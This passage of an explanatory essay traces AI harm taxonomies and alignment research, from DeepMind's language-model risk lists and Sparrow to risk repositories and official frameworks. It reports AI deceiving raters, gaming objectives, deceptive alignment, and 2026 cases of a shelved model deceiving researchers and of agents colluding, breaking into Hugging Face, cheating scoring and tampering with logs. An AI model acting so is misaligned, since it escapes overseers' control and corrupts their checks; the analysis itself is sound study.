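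The damage was greater for some groups than for others, so a filter meant to protect minorities from abuse could make a model less useful to them. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict. African American English made up only 0.07% of the training documents to begin with, and filtering widened its disadvantage. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested other methods and also found that they made models worse at predicting harmless tweets.

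Loss can also fail to detect this kind of damage. Suppose an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least a. The filtered model then gives that text at least a times its old probability, so the loss per token can rise by no more than

−ln(a) ÷ n

where n is the number of tokens. A filter that blocked 99% of all text about actresses (a = 0.01) would add at most 0.046 to the loss on a passage of 100 tokens. The model's normal loss was about 2.4, so an engineer who looked only at that figure could easily overlook the filter's effect.

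*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) later gave another reason to question data filtering. In its experiments, models trained on more toxic text initially produced more of it, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other features, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. Too much toxic text could weaken this effect, and the study covered only toxicity, so it doesn't justify leaving private phone numbers in the data. It does show that removing toxic text from training data can make a later remedy less effective.

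### Sparrow's 23 rules

In September 2022 a DeepMind team that included Weidinger, Isaac and Gabriel turned part of the taxonomy into training rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) described Sparrow, a conversational agent that could search the web and was trained to follow 23 rules. One rule forbade threats, and another forbade claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs.

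DeepMind's researchers couldn't base their chatbot's rules only on the mistakes of the model they started from, because it seldom wrote anything harmful unless someone provoked it. They searched published research for likely failures and took candidates from three areas of the taxonomy: discrimination, misinformation and human-computer interaction. They consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. The project left out harms such as energy use, because rating a chatbot's replies can't reduce them.

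Paid raters received one rule at a time and tried to make Sparrow break it. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies. The researchers used these judgements to train programs that predicted whether a reply would break a rule and which reply people would prefer. They then rewarded Sparrow for replies that did well on both, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

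Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind said in its announcement that the original model had broken the rules about three times as often. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations, since most of them aren't trying to cause any, but a skilled attacker with more time might succeed more often.

Training did not reduce Sparrow's violations of its rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against minorities, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support a bad answer. They had also collected fewer examples for these rules to spare the raters distress, which may have left users less protected.

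Specific rules made the raters' work more reliable, with agreement of 0.53 on particular rules and 0.37 on whether a conversation was harmful in general. But rules cover only the harms their writers anticipated. When raters looked for any kind of harm, they found one that no rule covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations. All 19 involved misinformation or information hazards, and the researchers had drawn no rules from the taxonomy's section on information hazards.

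The training also increased some biases. Glaese and colleagues scored bias from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always favours the stereotype and 0 means an even balance. On a test of pronouns and occupations, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions that gave too little information to answer, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10, mostly because Sparrow had become less likely to answer "I don't know". The rule against stereotypes could not prevent distributional harms. For example, every reply could comply with the rule even if Sparrow rarely mentioned women across many conversations about famous scientists.

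Gopher and Sparrow are now obsolete, and Sparrow never became a public product, but companies still combine written rules with human ratings. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that this method can enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. Better models don't remove that weakness, so much depends on who writes the rules.

### Three layers of testing

These experiments mostly examined what a model wrote. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that such tests were necessary but could not show whether anyone would be harmed. They borrowed the point from safety engineering, where testing each part separately can miss accidents caused by the way parts and people interact. For example, a medical chatbot might do well in every exam and still harm patients if the nurses using it are too busy to notice its few mistakes.

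They proposed testing in three layers and used misinformation to illustrate them. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

- *Capability.* Researchers check how often the chatbot's answers are false. They also need to judge whether people would believe the false ones. A video of a scuba-diving cat is false but unlikely to mislead anyone.
- *Human interaction.* Researchers test whether voters believe the wrong deadline, check it or act on it. They can also test remedies, which may backfire. In earlier research, labelling some stories as false made people more likely to believe false stories without a label.
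- *Systemic impact.* Researchers look for effects on society, such as lower turnout or less trust in official information. These appear only after many people have used the chatbot, and other causes, such as a dull election, can produce them too.

The election tests of 2024 and 2026 measured only capability. They measured how many answers were wrong, but not whether anyone missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

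A test can also measure the wrong thing. One test for harmful stereotypes included the link between "Norwegian" and "salmon", according to a review that Weidinger and colleagues cited, so a model could score badly on it without insulting anyone.

The researchers divided the testing among several groups. A model's developer would be mainly responsible for testing its capabilities, and the company that builds a product with it would test how people use it. Governments and other outsiders would be best placed to study its effects on society. This spread responsibility more widely than the 2021 report had, although Google would still be responsible for two of the three kinds of testing for its own chatbot. The researchers also wanted people outside the development team to run the final safety tests and keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass without making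 it safer.

### The missing tests, from 2023 to 2026

Weidinger and colleagues collected every test they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They included only tests already used on generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video.

The survey found 83 tests for stereotypes, toxicity and related harms. This was one of the better-covered areas, but 60 of the 83 dealt only with text, and 14 concerned the link between occupations and two genders. Few tests covered religion, age, disability or social class. There were even fewer for leaks and dangerous information, for harm to people's independence, and for effects on jobs and the environment. Across all areas, 75% of the tests examined text. Four examined audio and none examined video.

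Most tests also covered only the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues thought this was partly because companies mainly published capability tests when they announced new models. The group may have missed some tests in its count, and a large number of tests doesn't guarantee good ones, but an area with no tests was plainly a problem.

The gap in safety testing for video generators has narrowed. In 2024, for example, Yibo Miao and colleagues published T2VSafetyBench, which tests them for 12 kinds of unsafe output.

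Progress on human interaction has been slower. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that most safety tests still judged single replies to prompts written by researchers. The tests that used longer conversations usually assumed the user was trying to misuse the model. Both kinds of test could miss a lonely person who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, because neither the person nor any single reply looks dangerous.

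By 2026 researchers had begun to study ordinary use over longer periods. The persuasion studies by Velez and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for weeks or months, a kind of human interaction test that was rare in 2023. These tests are slow, and Google replaces its models so often that a study lasting several months may describe a model that few people still use.

Evidence about effects on society remains the weakest. Employment figures for call centres and freelance writers cover whole occupations, but they can't isolate the effect of one model, and they come out after people have lost work.

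*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers published about their models with what outsiders found. The developers' reports were sparse, and those on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Academics and non-profit organisations covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but outsiders can't measure the energy used in a private data centre or find out what a company pays its content moderators. In interviews for the paper, developers said such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulator required them.

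## How the taxonomies differed from alignment research

Nine months before the 2021 report, six DeepMind researchers published *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), another account of how language models could go wrong. They started from developers' mistakes and asked what a system might do if its developers had trained it towards something other than what they wanted.

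Safety researchers had mostly studied *delegate agents*, which carry out tasks for a person and often act in the physical world, like the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Kenton and colleagues disagreed with those who thought *language agents*, their name for systems that only produce text, had little potential to cause serious harm, because such systems can mislead or persuade readers. Companies can also release software faster than robots. They thought a system restricted to text would be easier to control, and saw this as a reason to work on language agents first.

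### Specifying the wrong thing

Kenton and colleagues called the developer's mistake *misspecification*, a gap between what the designer intended and what they built. It can occur in the training data, in the training process, or in how the system handles conditions that were absent from training.

Web pages are misspecified data because they contain errors and prejudices that nobody wants a model to learn. Kenton and colleagues also expected text written by models to end up in training data, which would make later models more confident in existing mistakes.

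A designer can specify the wrong behaviour by choosing the wrong training process, even when the data are good. Suppose people sometimes stop a robot when it goes outside, and its designer wants it to ignore the chance of being stopped. *Q-learning*, a standard learning method, values each action by the best that could follow it, so the robot learns to ignore the interruptions. *SARSA*, another standard method, values each action by what the robot goes on to do, interruptions included, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

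Language agents have a similar problem when their answers affect the world. A system rewarded for accurate predictions might announce that a bank is about to fail and make the prediction come true by causing customers to withdraw their money.

Kenton and colleagues cited a test by Kevin Lacker as an example of unfamiliar conditions. Lacker asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it answered as if the question made sense. Another tester found that putting a few examples of sensible replies to nonsense questions in the prompt often helped, but GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many such questions.

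### Deception, manipulation and gaming

Kenton and colleagues discussed four kinds of behaviour that could result: deception, manipulation, gaming the objective, and harmful content such as discriminatory text or dangerous advice. The taxonomy also covers harmful content.

They adapted their definition of deception from research on animals, which can deceive each other without anyone having to prove what they intend. A bird might give a false alarm call, for example, to scare its rivals away from food. A language agent deceives a person if:

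1. the person receives a message from it, or notices that there is no message;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and that would be appropriate if the message were true; and
3. the message is false.

"Benefit" can mean whatever training rewards, such as a higher rating. A false statement that brings the agent no benefit is an *error*. The distinction is useful because errors can have many causes, including chance, while developers can change what they reward. White lies count as deception under this definition because the authors wanted people to know when a system's statements were untrue, even if those statements helped them.

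Manipulation also has to benefit the agent, but here the person responds because the agent has bypassed their reasoning, given them a faulty belief or emotion, or put them under pressure. An agent might flatter a user or threaten to end the conversation. Kenton and colleagues admitted that the definition was broad enough to include a sad story or a graphic warning about smoking. They were most worried about an agent manipulating the people who rate it, or persuading someone to give it access to the internet.

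Gaming the objective is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise text, using a second program to predict which summaries people would like. After enough training, the summaries got high predicted scores but low ratings from people. The bargaining programs that learned to feign interest in worthless objects also gamed their objective. Their designers forgot to require normal language, and the programs developed a language people could not understand.

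Kenton and colleagues offered few remedies. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. They acknowledged that a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth, and that debate might therefore train systems to deceive more skilfully.

### The authors the two works share

*Alignment of Language Agents* had six authors, four of whom, Zac Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving, also wrote both versions of the taxonomy. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, commented on drafts of the alignment paper and the 2022 taxonomy. In 2022, Weidinger, Irving and Gabriel worked together again, with Rauh, Mellor and others, on *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, which proposed ways to turn predicted harms into rigorous tests.

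DeepMind's language model research therefore did not divide neatly into two separate camps, at least in 2021 and 2022. The wider field that Roytburg and Miller mapped may still divide that way, because a company that employs both kinds of researcher can produce joint papers more easily than most universities can.

The authors seem to have divided the subject deliberately. Kenton and colleagues listed seven issues that they were leaving to other work:

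- malicious use;
- accidental misuse by people who misunderstand a system's output;
- unfair distribution of the benefits;
- worse performance for some languages and dialects;
- undue trust in systems that seem human;
- lost jobs; and
- the value judgements involved in deciding what an ideal answer would be.

The taxonomy has entries for the first six. Gabriel had already written about the seventh.

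### The two approaches compared

| | The taxonomies | *Alignment of Language Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A harm to people or the environment | An agent's behaviour, compared with what its designer wanted |
| Cause of harm | Training data and methods, malicious users, product design, unequal access | A designer's mistake in specifying the task |
| Who is harmed | Often particular groups, such as speakers of African American English | Usually "the human" who talks to the agent |
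| Time horizon | Current models and fairly similar ones | Current models and much more capable future ones |
| Standard of evidence | Documented cases for observed risks, and related technologies for anticipated ones | Definitions, small experiments and reasoning about future systems |
| Remedy | Technical changes, product design, public policy and consultation | Better objectives, human feedback and debate |

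Alignment failures and the harms in the taxonomy don't always coincide. If a government trains a model to find its critics' posts and the model finds them all, it is aligned with its designers, but the taxonomy lists surveillance as a harm. Cheating by a model in a test that no customer ever sees is a clear failure of alignment, but the taxonomy doesn't cover it until it harms someone.

A documented case is evidence that a harm is possible, but it is little help in predicting harms from systems that don't exist yet. Reasoning about future systems can help people anticipate harms earlier, but it is hard to tell which of the imagined failures will happen.

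### One wrong dose, two explanations

Weidinger and colleagues used wrong medical doses as an example of misinformation that can cause physical harm. People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take the drug methotrexate once a week. If a patient asks a chatbot how often to take it and the chatbot answers "once a day", the patient could die from taking the weekly dose every day.

The taxonomy attributes the false answer to its high probability. Most tablets are taken daily, so after "Take your tablets once a" the model might give "day" a probability of 0.6 and "week" 0.3 (the numbers are invented). It has applied the pattern for more common drugs to this one. The model gains nothing if the patient believes the answer, so Kenton and colleagues would call this an error.

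The alignment explanation is that people rewarded the false answer. Suppose the model usually got the dose right at first, but the company then trained it on ratings from people who weren't pharmacists. They gave "once a day" an average of 8 out of 10, because it sounded normal, and "once a week" only 6. If d is the share of replies that say "day", the average rating is

8d + 6(1 − d) = 6 + 2d

The rating rises with d, so training pushes the model to output "day" every time. This meets the definition of deception, because the raters believed a false message and responded with a reward. By that definition, the model deceived the raters but not the patient, because the patient's reaction doesn't affect the model's reward unless the company also trains it on users' ratings.

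In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues did not make this distinction. They wrote that when a model causes a false belief, this "may be best understood as 'deception'", which would cover both cases. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues removed "deception" from that sentence but kept the warning that false beliefs could lead to AI safety risks, citing *Alignment of Language Agents*.

The remedies differ too. If the model has confused two drugs, the company can connect it to a medical reference work. If the ratings caused the error, the model may learn to ignore the reference work whenever the raters prefer another answer, so the company needs better raters. The company can look for the cause by asking the model to complete a pharmacist's leaflet as well as answer the patient. If it writes "week" in the leaflet and "day" to the patient, lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

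Some of the taxonomy's remedies work in either case. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model could give no answer on sensitive subjects. They also thought it might be impossible to give strong enough safety assurances for some very high-stakes uses, which would limit where people should use language models. A company that followed this advice would not need to know why the dose was wrong, but its chatbot would also withhold correct answers from patients who had nobody else to ask.

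### Whose wishes should a system follow?

Aligning a system with "what a human wants" does not specify which human or which of their wishes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divided alignment into a technical question, how to make a system reliably follow a set of values, and a normative question, which values it should follow.

Some researchers hoped to finish the technical part of alignment first and choose the values later. Gabriel called this the "simple thesis" and doubted it, because the way engineers build a system may affect which values they can give it. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. Maximizing reward resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most happiness overall, but fits less easily with rights.

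Suppose a system could make 100 people happier by 1 point each by publishing one person's medical records, which would make that person 50 points less happy. Total happiness would rise by 50 points, so a system that maximises it would publish the records. A right to privacy would forbid this. Programmers could subtract a penalty for breaking the right, but the gains to a large enough crowd would outweigh any fixed penalty.

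Learning values from people's behaviour does not avoid the problem either, since somebody has to decide whose behaviour to copy. Even if the system learned exactly what people do, that would not show that they ought to do it.

Gabriel then compared six possible targets for alignment. The table applies them to an invented case, in which a smoker tells a shopping assistant, "Never let me run out of cigarettes."

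| Target | What the assistant might do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Fill the house with cigarettes | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | Keep a spare packet in the cupboard | People can intend to harm themselves or others |
| Revealed preferences | Buy more as the smoker smokes more | Behaviour can reflect addiction, malice or low expectations |
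| Informed preferences | Buy what the smoker would want if rational and fully informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Refuse, because smoking is unhealthy | Something can be good for one person and wrong another, as theft can |
| Values | Weigh the smoker's freedom against harm to the family | People disagree about values |

Gabriel preferred the last target because moral principles can include the others. For example, a principle could let people direct their own assistants as long as they didn't harm anyone else. But that target raises the hardest question, which is who chooses the principles.

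Gabriel argued that finding the true moral theory would not settle which values AI should follow, because reasonable people would still disagree, and whoever built the theory into a powerful system would be imposing it on them. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel looked for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considered three ways of finding them.

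The first approach is to look for values that people already share. People support human rights for different religious and philosophical reasons, so a system that respected those rights might be acceptable to most of them. However, people agree more on what nobody may do to a person, such as torture, than on what everyone is owed, such as health care. The many published codes of AI ethics also have less in common than they appear to. A review of 84 documents found common themes such as fairness and transparency, but large differences in what these meant, and few contributions from Africa or South America.

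The second is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their wealth, beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and that they might also require it to give the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. Under that strong condition, a perfectly obedient chatbot that served only rich countries would be misaligned, so Gabriel's idea of alignment could include the unequal access that the taxonomy lists as a separate harm.

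The third is to combine people's opinions by voting or public discussion. Even simple votes can fail to produce a clear answer. Suppose three voters rank privacy, safety and freedom:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Safety | Freedom |
| B | Safety | Freedom | Privacy |
| C | Freedom | Privacy | Safety |

Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to freedom, and two prefer freedom to privacy, so each option would lose to another in a two-way vote. Gabriel didn't see this as a reason to abandon democracy, because a vote can give a decision legitimacy that a company's own choice would lack.

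The argument starts from the moral belief that people are free and equal, which some people reject, so it can't avoid imposing values altogether. It does impose fewer than a single complete moral theory would. The larger practical problem is that Gabriel did not explain why a company competing to sell AI would submit its principles to a vote.

In the paper, Gabriel thanked DeepMind alignment researchers such as Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, as well as Sean Legassick and William Isaac from the ethics side. He also thanked Bostrom, Felten, Manyika and Coyle, four of the unit's six outside fellows, which is some evidence that the fellows contributed to research after the launch.

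### What each approach leaves out

An alignment researcher could object that the taxonomy has no entry for a system that pursues goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues described how this might happen, drawing on work by Evan Hubinger and others. Training rewards behaviour, so a system with the wrong goal can still be rewarded if that goal leads it to behave correctly during training. In the worst case, called *deceptive alignment*, the system behaves well because this helps it achieve that goal later. As of 2021, nobody had shown this in a language model.

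The taxonomy comes closest to this in its entry on manipulation. Weidinger and colleagues warned that conversational agents might learn to deceive people "to achieve an overarching objective". But that entry concerns what happens to a user in a conversation, and in most of the other entries a model either makes mistakes or does what a malicious person asks.

This omission affects the other 21 risks as well. A company might test its model for insults, leaks and false statements and find very few. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the company will be reassured about all of those harms even though nobody is safer.

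Sociotechnical researchers object that alignment leaves out institutions and power. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper. They examined real accidents and found that the vocabulary of AI safety described some of what had gone wrong. But that vocabulary defined an accident as a departure from the designer's intention, and they argued that researchers also had to study the organisations that used the systems.

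The Royal Free case illustrates their point. The dispute over Streams was about the transfer of patients' records, not whether the app did what its designers intended, so better alignment would not have settled it.

In the journal *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, applied similar reasoning to advanced AI. They argued that technical work was not enough to make AI safe, and that technologists should not decide alone which risks matter or whose values a system should follow. Even a fully controllable system could give its owner too much power over others.

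Alignment researchers can answer that institutions need technical knowledge to enforce their decisions. A parliament can require chatbots to be honest, but the law will do little if nobody knows how to train an honest chatbot or recognise a dishonest one. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace alignment research with regulation, but it doesn't answer Lazar and Nelson, who wanted technical work to continue as part of a broader approach.

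### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the taxonomy, later questioned the division between social harms and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, as in the familiar story of a superintelligence that escapes control and seizes power, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms build up and weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock.

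Several harms in the taxonomy could combine in this way. Fake news might make people distrust all news, including official warnings. Job losses might worsen political conflict, and cheap surveillance might help a government silence people who propose solutions. If hackers then used AI to shut down the electricity supply, a country that could once have coped might collapse. This could happen even if no single AI system had that goal or was very intelligent.

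If Kasirzadeh is right, work on disinformation or unemployment is also work on existential risk, and it makes less sense for the two camps to compete for money and attention. The argument is also a reason to study how harms interact, which is easy to miss when they are listed separately.

It is hard to show that the harms would keep accumulating. Societies adapt, as when banks improve their fraud checks or voters learn to distrust anonymous posts. Many countries have survived wars and depressions far worse than anything language models have caused so far. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since hidden persuasion had little effect in ordinary use, while hacking advanced quickly. The theory is hard to test because nobody knows where the point of no return would be. Almost any social problem could also be called existential if someone imagined a long enough chain of consequences. Kasirzadeh's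 argument works much better as a reason not to dismiss the accumulative route than as an estimate of how likely it is.

### The omission tested in 2026

By 2026 companies were treating misalignment as a practical problem. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The failure concerned the ability that made the model valuable, since OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

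A month earlier, the AI testing organisation METR had reported on a more serious case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to work separately. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

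Kenton and colleagues had described much of this in 2021. Tricking the scoring program is an example of gaming the objective, and altering the logs would have interfered with people's checks on the work. The researchers were less accurate about the method, because they imagined an agent persuading a person to give it more freedom, while the agents of 2026 could run programs and broke in by themselves.

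The taxonomy included code for cyber attacks, but it placed this risk under malicious uses, where a person intends the harm. It did not cover the cause of this attack, since nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. A company that relied on the taxonomy might therefore have watched its customers for signs of bad intentions and paid too little attention to its own agents.

Both cases also support the sociotechnical critics. OpenAI's tests detected a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public was protected because managers were willing to give up a planned October release. A company under more pressure could have seen the same results and released the model. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators depended on OpenAI for access and worked on its premises for six days in total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported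 that METR wanted companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or at least review the worst ones. The researchers would try to establish what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. These questions are technical, but outsiders can't answer them without a right to see the evidence.

The taxonomy should not be blamed for missing events outside its stated scope, which was current models and their close successors. The models of 2021 mostly answered one prompt at a time and could not have run a hacking campaign for days. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that many of their risks "intersect with longer-term concerns" and referred readers to other work on those concerns, including *Alignment of Language Agents*.

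The reply is more convincing for escaping agents than for gaming the objective. OpenAI's summarising model had gamed its objective by 2020, and four of the taxonomy's authors had discussed that example in *Alignment of Language Agents*. The taxonomy included risks that nobody had yet seen in language models, so it could also have included one that researchers had seen on a small scale. The authors may have left it out because the bad summaries hadn't hurt anyone.

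Referring readers to a second paper also works only if they read it, and people who borrow a list often take just its headings. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from the 2022 taxonomy's six areas and added a seventh for failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals.

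## How later risk lists used and changed the taxonomy

Peter Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, built *The AI risk repository* because researchers were using the same words for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model won't repeat someone's phone number, or that a government can't use AI to spy on its citizens. The team wanted one set of categories that anyone could use to sort the risks on other researchers' lists.

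Their searches found 17,288 articles. They used a program that learned which articles were relevant, so they could stop after checking the titles and abstracts of 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43, and by December 2025 they had added another 31 suggested by experts. The 74 documents contained 1,725 risks. An earlier version of the database had just over 700, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*.

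The researchers sorted the risks using a method called *best-fit framework synthesis*. They picked an existing list of categories, tried to place a sample of risks in it, changed the categories to make room for whatever didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. They started from the 2022 taxonomy because it and its related papers were among the most cited in their collection and its categories were among the most comprehensive.

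### What the repository kept and added

The final version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Six of the domains are recognisably the areas from 2022.

| Area in 2022 | Domain in the repository | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Norms that exclude people no longer have their own entry |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Adds attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data |
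| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Adds the loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Brings back weapons, which the 2022 version had dropped |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Adds people handing over too many decisions; drops the entry on assistants' implied gender |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Adds races between developers and weak regulation |
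| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | New |

The seventh domain has six subdomains: systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, decisions nobody can explain, the welfare of AI systems that might have feelings, and trouble caused by AI systems interacting. It is now the largest domain, with 26% of all the risks, and 78% of the documents mention at least one of its subdomains. The list that Slattery and colleagues started with therefore lacked the most common type of risk in the literature. But the domain is broad, and slightly more documents mention unreliability (56%) than systems that pursue their own goals (49%).

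The repository also dropped the labels "observed" and "anticipated". Instead, its researchers recorded whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. A chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number would count as an unintentional harm caused by AI after release. Only 13% of the risks arise before release, so Weidinger and colleagues were not unusual in paying little attention to the harms of building a model.

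By the repository's count, the 2022 taxonomy covers 13 of the 24 subdomains, while the average document covers eight. This comparison somewhat favors the 2022 taxonomy because the repository's researchers built their categories from it. They acknowledged that a starting framework acts as a "lens" and can distort what other authors meant. The 74 documents also include three by Weidinger and colleagues, so a risk that DeepMind's researchers repeated in all three is counted three times.

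Another weakness is that only one person coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would put the same risks in the same categories. The categories are spreading anyway. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the MIT team helped sort more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by attributes including the AI risks they cover.

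### Sorting by who gets hurt

Renee Shelby, a sociologist at Google, and colleagues organised *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) differently. They reviewed 172 pieces of computing research on all kinds of algorithms, not only language models, and grouped the harms by what happens to people:

- *Representational harms* include stereotypes and insults.
- *Allocative harms* include lost jobs and loans.
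- *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a product works worse for some users. Someone whose accent a voice assistant can't follow has to repeat every request, may feel unwelcome, and may give up on it.
- *Interpersonal harms* damage people's relationships, health, privacy or control over their lives. An example is a man who uses software to track a former partner.
- *Social system harms* affect whole societies, for instance through false election news or pollution.

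This removes some of the overlap in the DeepMind taxonomy. The chatbot that posed as a doctor and recommended the wrong dose fell into two of DeepMind's areas, whereas Shelby and colleagues would record one harm, to the patient's health. But an engineer also needs to know whether the wrong dose or the false claim to be a doctor misled the patient, because the remedies are different. DeepMind's areas are better for making that distinction.

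The review also showed that researchers had studied stereotypes and lost opportunities in depth and broadly agreed about them, but had neglected other harms. Shelby and colleagues thought the other types probably included harms that nobody had yet described well, and hoped that research with the affected communities would help. The five types do not include failures such as a system pursuing its own goals. A list of harms to people can include the damage such a system causes, but it gives readers no reason to look for the failure before someone is hurt.

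### Alignment with four parties

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, brought the two traditions closer together. Its many authors included Weidinger, Isaac, Kenton, Shelby and the former fellow Manyika. The 2022 taxonomy mostly concerned text that a person might act on, but an assistant can send an email or make a payment itself.

Gabriel and colleagues counted an assistant as misaligned if it favoured itself, its user, its developer or society too much, and they listed six ways in which this can happen:

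| Who gains | At whose expense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The user | It manipulates the user to reach a goal of its own |
| The assistant | Society | It spreads false stories to reach that goal |
| The user | Society | It helps a landlord harass tenants |
| The developer | The user | It hides the button for cancelling a subscription |
| The developer | Society | It makes hospitals depend on a product that isn't safe enough |
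| Society | The user | It reports users to the police for legal but unpopular opinions |

The first two rows cover what AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about, and the next three include many of the harms in the taxonomy. Under this definition, a model that finds a government's critics is misaligned even if it works exactly as its designers intended, because it serves its user at other people's expense. The last row is a useful addition because a company could otherwise justify any restriction on users by appealing to the public good.

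But under this definition, almost any harm from an assistant counts as misalignment, and an engineer can't test for misalignment without deciding how much each party is owed. For example, a landlord is entitled to send a tenant one firm reminder about the rent, and perhaps two, but no formula determines how many reminders amount to harassment.

According to *The AI risk repository*, the report on assistants covers seven subdomains that the 2022 taxonomy did not, including attacks on AI systems, loss of human control and systems with their own goals. It lacks four that the taxonomy had: unfair discrimination, unequal performance, the devaluing of creative work, and environmental harm. The omission of environmental harm looks like a coding error, because the report has a chapter on environmental impact.

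### Three official and company lists

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, added a profile of generative AI to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to help organisations manage the technology's risks. The profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation" (false statements that a model presents with confidence) and environmental damage. In an earlier draft, NIST asked readers whether to group them into technical problems, misuse and effects on society. In the final version, it kept the risks in alphabetical order and offered that grouping only as an option.

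NIST's list is the closest of the three to the DeepMind taxonomy, but it has no entry for lost jobs and adds problems the taxonomy left out, such as faulty components bought from a supplier. The list is voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses generative AI, from Google to a bank with a customer service chatbot.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a much narrower audience. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET called its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their strongest models. The chapter applies only to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. It covers the models but not the products that other companies build with them, such as companion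 apps.

Under the chapter, companies must first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). That list is broad enough to include discrimination, privacy and the environment, but companies must then decide which of the risks are systemic. Four automatically count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over an AI system.

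Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers nearly the same four risks. Google added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the code came out, though this doesn't prove that the code was the reason. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

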